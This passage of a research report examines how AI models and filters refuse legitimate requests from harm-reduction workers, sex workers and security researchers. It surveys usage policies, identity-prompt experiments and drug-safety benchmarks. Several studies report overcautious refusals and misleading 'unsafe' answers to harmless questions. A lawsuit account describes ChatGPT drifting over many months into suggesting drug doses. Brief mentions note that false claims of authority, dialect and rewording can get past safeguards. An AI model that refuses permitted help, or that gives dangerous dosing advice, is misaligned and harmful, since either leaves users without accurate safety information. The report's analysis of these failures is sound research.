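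OpenAI abandoned this plan for "erotica for verified adults" in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reported that investors and some OpenAI teams were worried about safety. Investors had seen xAI's chatbot Grok generate illegal sexual images of children. OpenAI also worried that minors would get access, because its age-prediction system was wrong more than 10% of the time. The usage policies that took effect in November 2026 don't include an adult tier.

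Protecting children is a strong reason for limiting AI models, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. The reputational goal matters for any test modelled on business necessity, because a company could restrict a stigmatised subject to protect its reputation even when the answers would endanger nobody.

The abandoned plan would mainly have helped people who write or sell erotic material, and would not have settled whether a sex worker can get help with screening clients. OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on adult erotica, but its Model Spec has allowed it only in some contexts. A refusal to write an explicit caption could therefore count as a false refusal under the usage policies but a correct one under the Model Spec, so an audit should state which document it used.

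### Harm-reduction workers

Neither company's usage policy mentions harm reduction. Anthropic bans illegally making, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances, but does not list taking them. On a plain reading, an outreach worker may ask what happens when somebody mixes heroin with benzodiazepines. An older Anthropic policy was worded more broadly and prohibited instructions on how to "facilitate the exchange of illegal substances or goods".

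OpenAI's ban on illicit activities is less clear. The more natural reading is that it targets people who make or trade drugs, but possessing heroin is a crime in most countries, so a strict reader could argue that advice on injecting it more safely assists an illicit activity. Both companies also prohibit helping anyone to commit suicide or harm themselves, and a question about how soon breathing may fail can look like a request for such help.

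Anthropic allows medical advice on two conditions. A qualified person must review any recommendation about an individual's dose, treatment or symptoms before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. General explanations of how a drug or treatment works are exempt. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, but needs a licence only where the law requires one, so someone with years of experience at a needle exchange could arguably qualify. The needle exchange would break the rule if it put a chatbot on its website to answer individual questions about doses and nobody checked the answers.

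An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* restricted all tailored advice that requires a licence, including medical advice. In the current version, this restriction applies only to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. It therefore doesn't cover an outreach worker's own questions, but it might cover a needle exchange's chatbot.

### Security researchers

Of the three groups, security researchers have the clearest written protection. Anthropic prohibits looking for weaknesses in a system without its owner's permission, creating or distributing malware, and building tools to knock services offline. It exempts research on systems that users own, operate or have permission to test, and work within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the company added this section in 2025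 because more capable models could be used for malware and large-scale attacks. The hospital analyst may ask what a malicious script does, because this does not involve creating or distributing malware.

The exemption still leaves some ordinary research in doubt. Suppose a researcher installs a commercial program on their own laptop and looks for flaws without asking the developer. The researcher owns the laptop but not the program, and the policy doesn't define whether the "system" is the laptop or the program.

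OpenAI bans breaching "another's system" and "malicious or abusive cyber activity". This wording appears to leave room for defensive work, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't expressly exempt authorised testing. Researchers who study the weaknesses of either company's models also need that company's permission. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for such attempts.

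Anthropic's real-time filters on certain subjects may block requests that its policy permits. The company tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy."

### Who can obtain verified access

Both companies let some security professionals apply for looser restrictions. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and a similar programme for the life sciences. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gained two tiers for "approved defenders" in August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI advises starting with Blue for most defensive work. Blue gives access to general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for tasks that include finding vulnerabilities. Both tiers are meant for "explicitly authorized engagements", so a researcher with Daybreak access still needs permission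 from the owner of the system under test.

Neither usage policy specifies what proof of identity or occupation an applicant must supply. Anthropic says only that the criteria differ between programmes. These requirements could determine whether the programmes reduce a disparity or only shift it. If applicants need an employer, for example, freelance researchers and students will still face refusals that their colleagues at large firms can avoid.

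Anthropic presents these programmes as a way to handle dual-use and high-risk work. Requiring proof of occupation makes sense when an answer could do serious damage if misused, because such proof is harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat.

Neither company's usage policy names a comparable programme for outreach workers or sex workers. Anthropic gives its two programmes only as examples, so there may be others. Still, a programme designed like those for security professionals would suit these groups badly. Some outreach workers have a public health department to vouch for them, but others are volunteers who use drugs themselves and have no licence or contract to show. In most of the United States, a sex worker who proved their occupation would be giving a company evidence of a crime. They would also be telling Anthropic that they do work its policy forbids users to facilitate, and Anthropic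 may suspend accounts it suspects of violations.

Verification also can't fix every kind of refusal. Anthropic already allows authorised security research, so its cyber programme only has to stop the filters from blocking permitted work. But a sex worker may be refused because the policy bans facilitating prostitution, and loosening a filter would not change that ban.

Exceptions exist, but mostly for institutions. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers. OpenAI can exempt "specific partners" case by case, after considering who they are, what they plan to do, their safeguards and their commitments to comply. The only example in its policy is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A national harm-reduction charity could perhaps ask for such an exemption for its staff, but an individual sex worker is unlikely to get one.

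Verification may be the wrong solution for many requests from these two groups. Knowing that naloxone doesn't reverse benzodiazepines is useful to almost anyone who might witness an overdose. If an answer like this carries little risk, giving it to everyone would be simpler than asking outreach workers to identify themselves.

### Whether models follow the written rules

People who can't verify their occupation have to rely on what they tell the model. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, argues that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The revised Model Spec has a new subsection on context, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as guidance on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. In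 principle, this should help an outreach worker whose earlier conversations make their job obvious.

The updated Model Spec probably doesn't allow anything that OpenAI previously prohibited outright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed and that the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally the same. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

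*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) examines how far a model's behaviour can depart from its stated rules. The audit covered GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. It first asked each model to describe its rules for 45 categories of potentially harmful request, including when it would refuse and whether a professional context would change its answer. It then tested the model's behaviour with a separate set of prompts in fresh conversations.

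DeepSeek's stated rules required it to refuse every request in 34 of the 45 categories, but its behaviour in those categories matched the rules only 26% of the time on average. For instance, its rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. All four models gave the same type of rule, such as an absolute ban or a ban with exceptions, in only five categories.

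GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful prompts in their original form but only 23% after changes such as translation, misspelling or a switch of dialect. A written policy treats all these versions alike, so reading it would not reveal this difference in refusals.

The audit has some weaknesses. It compared models with their own descriptions of their rules rather than with the companies' policies. Its questions demanded precise answers, which Mittal acknowledges may have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models tested, classified the rules. A second model, GPT-4o, agreed with 156 of its 180 classifications.

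The audit's main score is also a poor measure of false refusals. o4-mini was the most consistent model overall, at 80%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. But the scoring method treated refusal as the correct response to every clearly harmful prompt, even when the model had said its rule allowed exceptions. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on those prompts. On a separate set of prompts, which Mittal describes as harmless despite sounding toxic, o4-mini refused 100% of the time and GPT-4.1 refused 48%. None of those refusals counted as a violation of the models' stated rules.

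## Experiments that change the identity in the prompt

A model's response can depend on what users say about themselves, even if the usage policy treats all users alike. Researchers measure this by sending the same request several times and changing only who appears to be asking.

Other experiments leave the user anonymous and change the group that the request is about. Both kinds produce refusal rates by race, religion or gender, so they are easy to confuse, but a refusal can have opposite effects on the group. Refusing to answer a transgender user's question about tax treats that user badly, whereas refusing to write abuse about transgender people probably protects them.

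### How a paired experiment works

Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 harmless requests twice, once with no introduction and once after the sentence "I work at a needle exchange." The model treats 170 of them the same way both times, refuses 24 only with the sentence, and refuses six only without it. The refusal rate is therefore 9 percentage points higher with the sentence. McNemar's test uses only the 30 requests that the model treated differently, because the other 170 show no effect of the sentence. If the sentence made no difference, the changes should go in each direction about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to six would occur by chance about once in 700 experiments.

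Comparing the same request under different identities controls for differences in difficulty between requests, but not for randomness in a model's answers. Many models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers can repeat each prompt or, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did, use a setting that always selects the most probable next word. They also have to allow for the number of comparisons they make, because an experiment with eight models and several identities will probably produce a few apparent effects by chance.

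### Stated identities

Some early evidence comes from GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT in early 2024. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) opened each conversation with a short user biography and followed it with a sensitive request, such as a question about how people cheat on tests. They made more than 225,000 requests and varied the user's age, gender, ethnicity, politics or favourite American football team in the biographies.

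The user's politics made a large difference to how often the model refused. It refused 76% of requests for right-wing arguments or policies when the user was a liberal and 44% when the user was a conservative. For left-wing requests, it refused liberals 40% of the time and conservatives 68%. The model also tended to treat fans of a football team with conservative supporters more like conservatives.

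The study's requests for dangerous or illegal information are closer to what security and harm-reduction workers ask about. GPT-3.5 refused these more often for women than for men, for younger users than for older ones, and for Asian-American users than for other ethnic groups. But these differences are less reliable than the political ones. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each identity, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on these requests. Incidental details in the biographies may therefore explain some of the gaps. For instance, the Asian-American biographies consistently named the country the user's family came from, while the white ones did not always.

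The experiment probably overstates how often identity matters in ordinary use, because Li, Chen and Saphra kept only requests that the model refused for some biographies and answered for others. They also didn't separate false refusals from correct ones.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 15 personas on 16 models, using three tasks and nine wordings of the prompt. In the two tasks on politeness and offensiveness, the models refused on average 14.67% of prompts that mentioned a Black person, 12.34% of those that mentioned a white person and 4.32% of those that mentioned a man. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When asked to rate offensiveness, one Llama 2 model refused 87.36% of the time and the largest Qwen2.5 model never refused. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas.

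However, their prompts asked how "a Black person", for example, would label a text, rather than presenting that person as the user, so a refusal may reflect caution about speaking for a whole group. The high refusal rate for white personas fits that explanation better than it fits prejudice against the user. Refusal rates also varied with the answer format. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of the offensiveness prompts that allowed it to explain its answer, about three times its average across all formats.

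### Separating the identity from the introduction

Any introduction can change how a model behaves, whatever identity it contains, so a paired experiment needs a neutral introduction for comparison. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) included one in a test of users who disclose a mental health condition. Yildirim gave eight models 176 harmful tasks that required several steps and software tools, along with a harmless counterpart of each. In one version of the prompt, users said nothing about themselves. In another, they introduced themselves as a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. The last version added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to this introduction.

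The table gives refusal rates on the harmless tasks for six of the models.

| | No introduction | Plain introduction | Introduction and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

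Opus 4.5 refused 18 percentage points more often when the user's introduction mentioned a mental health condition than when there was no introduction. But more than half of that increase came from the plain introduction (middle column), which describes an ordinary office worker with ordinary hobbies. Without that column, the whole increase would appear to come from the mental health condition. The plain introduction raised refusals significantly in both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

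The effect of the disclosure itself is uncertain. Refusals rose by 2.8 to 8.0 points in the three Claude models and changed by about one point or less in the other five. The increase in Opus 4.5 was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.013), but none of the changes were significant after correction for testing eight models. With only 176 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of a few points. Yildirim also tested disclosures of a physical disability and a chronic illness on three models, and these did not consistently have the same effect.

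The disclosure also lowered GPT-5.2's average score for completing the harmless tasks, from 62.3% with no introduction to 51.9%, although its refusal rate did not rise significantly. Counting only refusals would miss most of that drop.

In a different experiment, Haq and Saldías compared stated identities with dialects. They asked two models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, taken from a dataset based on Wikipedia. Some prompts began by stating that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others stated no identity, and their instructions were written in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English.

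Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the results on refusals come only from Gemma-3-12B, which failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times. Only 38 of these failures were open refusals. The other 1,705 were mostly requests for clarification, such as asking for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías counted such requests as "soft refusals" because the user must write another message to get an answer. Writing another message is a burden, but probably a small one compared with being refused an explanation of a drug interaction, so a study of refusal burden should count soft and open refusals separately.

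Users who said they were Black received 630 soft refusals, more than any other group. But users who said they were white or Singaporean received a combined 848, while users who wrote in standard English and said nothing about themselves received 95. As in Yildirim's experiment, much of the increase seems to come from stating any identity at all. The estimated refusal rate was still 7.5 percentage points higher for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white.

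Haq and Saldías suggest that stating an identity sets off safety filters and that dialect gets around them. The small number of open refusals makes this doubtful, especially since users who said they were white received the most (15 of 38). Dialect also did not generally make the model more willing to answer. African American Vernacular English produced 116 soft refusals, slightly more than standard English with no introduction, though Singlish produced only 16. A simpler explanation is that "I need help with this" sounds like the start of a conversation, so the model treated the unfinished sentence after it as a mistake. The standard English prompt with no introduction did not include those words.

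Introductions do not affect every model this way. In Li, Chen and Saphra's experiment with GPT-3.5, introductions did not raise the total number of refusals, but they made stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" less common. A detector that searched for those phrases would have falsely indicated a drop in refusals.

These introductions are also artificial, because few people state their race and job before asking for a sentence. They may still resemble the information a model receives when a chatbot saves details from a user's earlier conversations. But as Yildirim points out, a real product might store and retrieve such details differently, so the results may not apply to it.

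### Occupation

The project coordinator and the sales executive kept the same jobs throughout, so neither experiment measured the effect of an occupation. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for lawyers in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They chose four models small enough to run on a lawyer's own computer, which keeps confidential files private. They sent each model 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence, sex and illegal acts. Some versions of the prompts had no introduction, some began with "I am a defense lawyer", and others described the user as legal counsel at a national supreme court.

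Both introductions significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model. Across the study, refusal rates rose by a factor of 2 to 20. The supreme-court introduction generally had the larger effect. The exception was Qwen3, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts with no introduction and changed little with one.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the supreme-court introduction raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%, far more than the 10-point rise in the invented example of security workers. In German, the rate rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused almost nothing in any language, so a law firm could avoid most of the problem by using either of them.

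The experiment did not include a neutral occupation such as teaching, so some of the increase may again come from the prompt having any introduction at all. The supreme-court claim had a larger effect, which suggests that its content mattered too. Kucherenko and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One possibility is that people who try to get around a model's safeguards often claim professional authority, so the model has learned to associate such claims with harmful requests. In that case, greater caution would be reasonable only if people who state a profession misuse answers more often than people who don't. The experiment did not test this, and all of its prompts were harmless.

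No published experiment of this kind appears to cover sex workers or outreach workers. For security workers, Kucherenko and colleagues cite a study in which refusals rose when cyber defenders said they had authorisation. Results for lawyers are a weak guide to how models treat sex workers and outreach workers. A model could respond very differently to someone who claims the authority of working for a supreme court than to someone who reveals that they sell sex, which is stigmatised and often illegal.

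An experiment on how a model treats outreach workers would be fairly inexpensive to run. Researchers could send the question about heroin and benzodiazepines with no introduction, then as a teacher, as a needle-exchange worker and as someone who uses heroin. Comparing the teacher's answer with the answer given without an introduction would show the effect of introducing oneself. Comparing the last two answers would show whether the model distinguishes between people who might both need the information to prevent a death.

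Sex work is harder to test because the request often reveals the occupation. But an estate agent who shows empty houses alone might also need a message asking a new client for identifying details. Researchers could attach each occupation to the same request for help writing that message and compare the refusal rates. The difference would show how much of the refusal comes from the sex worker's job rather than from asking a stranger for identifying details.

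### Requests about a group

Khorramrouz and Levy studied whether models refuse harmful requests against some groups more often than against others. They adapted 800 prompts to name each of 41 groups in turn, which gave 32,800 requests. One asked for an essay on why Canadians should not have important roles at technology firms. They sent the requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two configurations of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

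Among religious groups, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among those with the lowest. Transgender men and women had the lowest compliance rates of the five gender groups in every model except GPT-4o, where the differences were not significant. The results for full refusals are the most reliable, because Khorramrouz and Levy's automatic labels scored 98.4% against human judgements for full refusals but only about 55% for partial refusals and compliance.

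Every request in this experiment was harmful, so a higher refusal rate meant better protection for the group named. Groups such as Taoists were less protected because the models were more willing to write abuse about them. If a group's name also made models more likely to refuse harmless requests, it could burden that group. For example, a clinic might be refused a leaflet on safer injecting for sex workers who use drugs. The experiment can't show whether the words "sex worker" raise refusals, because it had no harmless requests and defined its groups by gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality.

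When people write about their own lives, the user is also the subject of the prompt. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) studied comedians who tried language models as writing tools. Many complained that the models rejected prompts for material from the perspective of someone with their identity. The researchers relied on the comedians' accounts and did not run a paired test, so it is unclear whether the models would have rejected the same prompts about other groups. A sex worker who asks for help with a memoir could face the same problem.

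### Filters and identity-related speech

A filter can block this kind of writing even when the main model would have helped. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on group names, such as "Jews" or "Gays". The services wrongly flagged descriptions of these groups and replies to hateful posts, and missed hateful messages that used coded language.

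*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran sentences from the web through four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guardrails, which are classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It also flagged 30.1% of sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. The other two guardrails showed gaps in the same direction.

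The sentences about each group had different content, so these were not paired comparisons. The sentences also came from a set that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. In the study's largest gap, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But a filter that searches for sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same Central American sentences, so Llama Guard may have flagged them for sexual material rather than for the people they mentioned. A paired test would replace "Guatemalan" with "Belgian" and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

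The study is more directly useful on sex work, though it offers only a few examples. All three guardrails flagged an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad and a sentence about webcam performers using sex toys, but none of the training-data filters did. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They marked 41 for removal because the sentences presented sex workers as sexual commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible. The two categories contained very similar material, which suggests that requests from sex workers would be hard to label consistently. Flagging an advertisement may be correct under a ban like Anthropic's on facilitating prostitution, and it doesn't show how the guardrails would treat a request for help with screening clients.

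Word lists used to filter training data pose a clearer risk. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such lists also remove non-pornographic text by sex educators and sex workers. Counting refusals does not measure this loss.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a harder test, because the same word can be friendly or abusive. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were more accurate than a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The systems agreed least with community members on the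 slur reclaimed by Black people.

One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so testing it on ordinary posts was somewhat unfair, but its errors show that a filter can completely fail to account for context.

Chance and Chang also tried to correct the errors by telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not violate its hate speech policy. On average, this written exception lowered ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for abusive ones. The model recognised more of the reclaimed posts, but it also became more likely to miss real abuse. An exception for harm reduction or security research could have the same drawback if the filter can't identify which requests the exception covers.

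## Test questions about drug safety, sex and sex work

Researchers can test directly whether models answer legitimate questions about drugs or sex. They write a set of questions that people in an occupation might ask, send every question to several models and score the answers. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can compare one model with another, or an old version with a new one. They also don't have to find or identify anyone in the occupation.

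### How a question set measures a burden

Such a test gives a false refusal rate for each kind of question, and researchers then have to weight those rates by how often a worker asks each kind. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 30% of questions about mixing drugs and 2% of questions about the symptoms of an overdose. If 80% of a worker's questions are about mixing drugs and 20% are about symptoms, the model would wrongly refuse 24.4% of them. For a worker with the opposite proportions, it would wrongly refuse 7.6%. A test with equal numbers of each question would give a rate of 16%, which is too low for the first worker and too high for the second.

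The scoring can hide a burden even if the questions are well chosen. The table shows how three scoring methods would rate possible answers to the outreach worker's question about heroin, benzodiazepines and naloxone.

| Answer | Refusal count | Score for quality | Test that treats refusal as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the subject | Refusal | Zero | Pass |
| Says only that mixing drugs is risky | Depends on the definition | Low | Pass |
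| Says that naloxone reverses both drugs | Not a refusal | Zero | Fail |
| Explains correctly what naloxone does and does not reverse | Not a refusal | Full marks | Fail |

A refusal count doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the one that could kill someone. A quality score does, but it gives the dangerous answer the same mark as a refusal. The last method suits requests that a model should refuse, but here it passes only unhelpful answers.

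### HRIPBench

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the drug-safety tests, put 2,160 questions to 11 models. Of these, 1,638 had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. Another 372 asked for a number, such as how quickly a drug takes effect, and 150 asked how risky it is to combine two drugs. Each question came with a reference answer from a published harm-reduction source.

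Ten of the 11 models gave a valid response, meaning one in the requested form, to at least 95% of the questions. Google's Gemma-3-27B did so for 88.5%. It gave valid responses to nearly all the yes-or-no questions and all the questions about combinations, but to only 33.3% of those that asked for a number. The overall rate understates this failure because only 17% of the questions asked for a number. If a worker asked all three kinds equally often, Gemma's rate would be about 78%.

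Gemma's failures may not have been refusals, since it mostly returned empty text without saying it would not help. Other models failed in different ways when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with relevant passages from harm-reduction sources added to each prompt. GPT-4.1's valid responses about drug combinations fell from 100% to 93.3%. The researchers attribute such drops to models rewording the risk category they were supposed to choose or going in circles without reaching an answer. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, fell from 82.7% to zero on the same questions because it printed only a placeholder for a source.

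Wang and colleagues suggest that the mention of illegal drugs may have triggered a response learned in safety training, or that the extra text may have made the instructions harder to follow. Their test can't separate these causes, but asking for the same kinds of numbers about ordinary medicines could. If Gemma also returned empty text when asked how long ibuprofen takes to work, the fault would probably be technical. An outreach worker gets no answer in either case, but the company would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

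A model can also respond to every question and still be too cautious to be useful. OpenBio-70B gave a valid response to every yes-or-no question, but it usually answered "No", and it answered "Yes" to only 15.4% of the questions for which that was correct. GPT-4.1 also responded to every question, but it wrongly answered "No" to 22% of those whose correct answer was "Yes". Telling someone that a safer practice is unsafe withholds help much as a refusal does, but it counts as a success in the response rate. With the added passages, GPT-4.1's rate of wrong "No" answers fell to 11.6%, so some of the caution seems to have come from missing knowledge.

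Other errors understated the danger. When the models gave numbers, usually fewer than 60% were correct, even with a generous margin of error. One o3-mini answer about ketamine gave an amount well above the reference figure. o4-mini described combining opioids with ketamine as low risk under medical supervision, while the reference source rates the combination as dangerous because people may vomit while unconscious. A company that reduced refusals without correcting such errors would raise its response rate but might injure more people.

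HRIPBench probably understates how often models refuse in ordinary use. The prompt for the yes-or-no questions told the model that it was answering a question about harm reduction, which most people would not think to say. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also generated the yes-or-no and numerical questions from the source documents, so they may not resemble what workers or drug users ask.

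### A test about injection filters

A smaller study, *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026), asked four models questions written by addiction specialists about filters that remove particles and bacteria from drugs before injection. These filters reduce infections among people who inject crushed tablets. The 12 prompts covered general information, practical problems and where to find supplies in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers compared the answers with guidance from harm-reduction services and awarded up to 60 points.

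| | General information | Practical problems | Local services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 89% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 distillation | 11% | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 4 | 7% | 29% | 25% | 18% |

Gemini and ChatGPT responded to every prompt. Llama 4 and the DeepSeek model refused to explain how to use a filter, and probably lost many of the 28 points for general information as a result. But the scores don't show how much of the gap came from refusals, because a missing answer and a completely wrong one both earned zero. The DeepSeek model also answered another prompt wrongly, saying that the equipment health experts recommend was "highly discouraged" because of infections and overdoses. Someone who believed this might inject without a filter, so the answer was arguably worse than the refusal.

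The DeepSeek result also shows that results depend heavily on the test. Choo and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained on DeepSeek R1's answers (a distillation), which they reached through another company's service, so their result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own chatbot. Wang and colleagues appear to have tested the same distillation, and it responded validly to 97.4% of their questions. One likely reason is that HRIPBench questions mostly called for a yes or a no, while those in the filter study called for practical steps.

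Twelve prompts are too few to estimate a refusal rate. A model that refused 22% of similar questions would still have about a one in 20 chance of answering all 12. The two people who scored the answers also knew which model had written each one. The prompts were in clear, standard English, which may have affected the results. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote a set of potentially unsafe requests in technical language, and all eight models they tested complied more often, by 8 to 19 percentage points. If the same is true of harm-reduction questions, a model may answer a nurse who uses technical terms but refuse someone who asks the same question using street names for drugs.

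Neither drug study directly measures the burden on outreach workers. Several of the filter prompts are written from the point of view of a person who injects drugs, with phrases like "my wheel filter is blocked", and HRIPBench's questions are written to resemble those of people who use drugs. Outreach workers would ask some of the same questions, but they might also want help with a training session or a leaflet. Neither study has a comparison group. Researchers could create one by pairing each question about illegal drugs with a similar question about prescription medicines that a pharmacist might ask.

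Both studies are also about older models. Choo and colleagues collected their answers in July 2025 and published them in October 2026, and they acknowledge that upgrades may limit how far the results apply. In their April 2026 review, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, de Vries and Schaub write that they knew of no studies that had evaluated language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools within addiction care. They call for safety tests designed for substance use.

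### The death of Sam Nelson

The strongest argument for refusing drug questions comes from cases in which a chatbot answered them. In November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, would give him a strong high. He wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose and could find little information online. According to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, ChatGPT refused and suggested that he speak to a health professional.

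He kept using ChatGPT for the next 18 months, for homework and conversations about anxiety as well as for drugs. According to Filter, a drug policy magazine, the refusals softened and the advice became more specific. ChatGPT eventually suggested doses and encouraged him to take more of one drug for a stronger effect. In May 2025 Nelson told his mother about his drug use and went to a clinic, where they agreed on a treatment plan. She found him dead the next day, after he took alcohol, kratom and the sedative Xanax.

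Nelson's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom (*California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The complaint calls the model, GPT-4o, an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach" (*Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, Daily Journal).

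Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT warned Nelson of the risk in the last conversation. His parents allege that it did not, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. In the chat log, ChatGPT apparently called the combination dangerous but then suggested an amount of Xanax anyway. If so, a scorer who looked only for a warning would have passed a response that may have contributed to Nelson's death.

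A fixed question set would probably have missed the failure in Nelson's case. Choo and colleagues used new accounts with no history and did not ask follow-up questions, so their method measures how a model responds to a single question from a new user. If ChatGPT had been tested that way in November 2023, it might well have refused Nelson's question every time. The failure developed over a long series of conversations, so a test could detect it only by continuing for many turns or by starting from a realistic history.

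Nelson's first question is also hard to label. He asked how to get a strong effect, which a policy could reasonably forbid a model to explain, but he also wanted to avoid an overdose. The initial refusal protected him from a bad answer but didn't tell him which combinations could kill him. A better answer might have declined to suggest an amount but explained the danger of adding sedatives or alcohol and when to call for help. A test that allows only "answered" and "refused" can't accurately record a partial answer like this.

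### What standard should apply

No US court has yet decided what reasonable care requires of a chatbot that gives drug advice. In *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon propose applying the standard for doctors. Prescribing heroin is a crime in the United States, but federal law doesn't prohibit doctors from advising patients who already use it, and professional guidelines recommend advice on safer use. Under the proposal, chatbots would likewise explain risks and interactions but not help anyone obtain or make illegal drugs. They would also refer people to addiction specialists and harm-reduction services.

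Under this standard, a blanket refusal can be a failure of care. Etkin and Joralemon argue plausibly that it drives people to less reliable sources, but they give no figures for how often this happens or how much harm results. Their standard also requires a model to distinguish people who want to be safer from people who want help obtaining or using drugs. Nelson's first message contained elements of both.

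US courts have developed similar rules for pharmacists. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knew about a customer's allergy had a duty to warn her or her doctor before supplying a drug that could trigger it. The same year, in *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy*, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a verdict against a pharmacy that had given a patient a list of side effects but omitted a serious one. If courts applied these rulings to chatbots, *Happel* would favour warning a user who mentions a dangerous combination, and *Cottam* would make an incomplete answer risky for the company. Neither case involved software, so courts might not extend the rulings to them.

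A company worried about liability could refuse more questions. The accusation of practising medicine without a licence has already spread beyond recreational drugs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one such suit. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. People harmed by a refusal are much less visible. If someone dies because a chatbot would not explain a drug interaction, the log records only a refusal, so lawsuits can't show whether harmful advice or harmful refusals cause more deaths.

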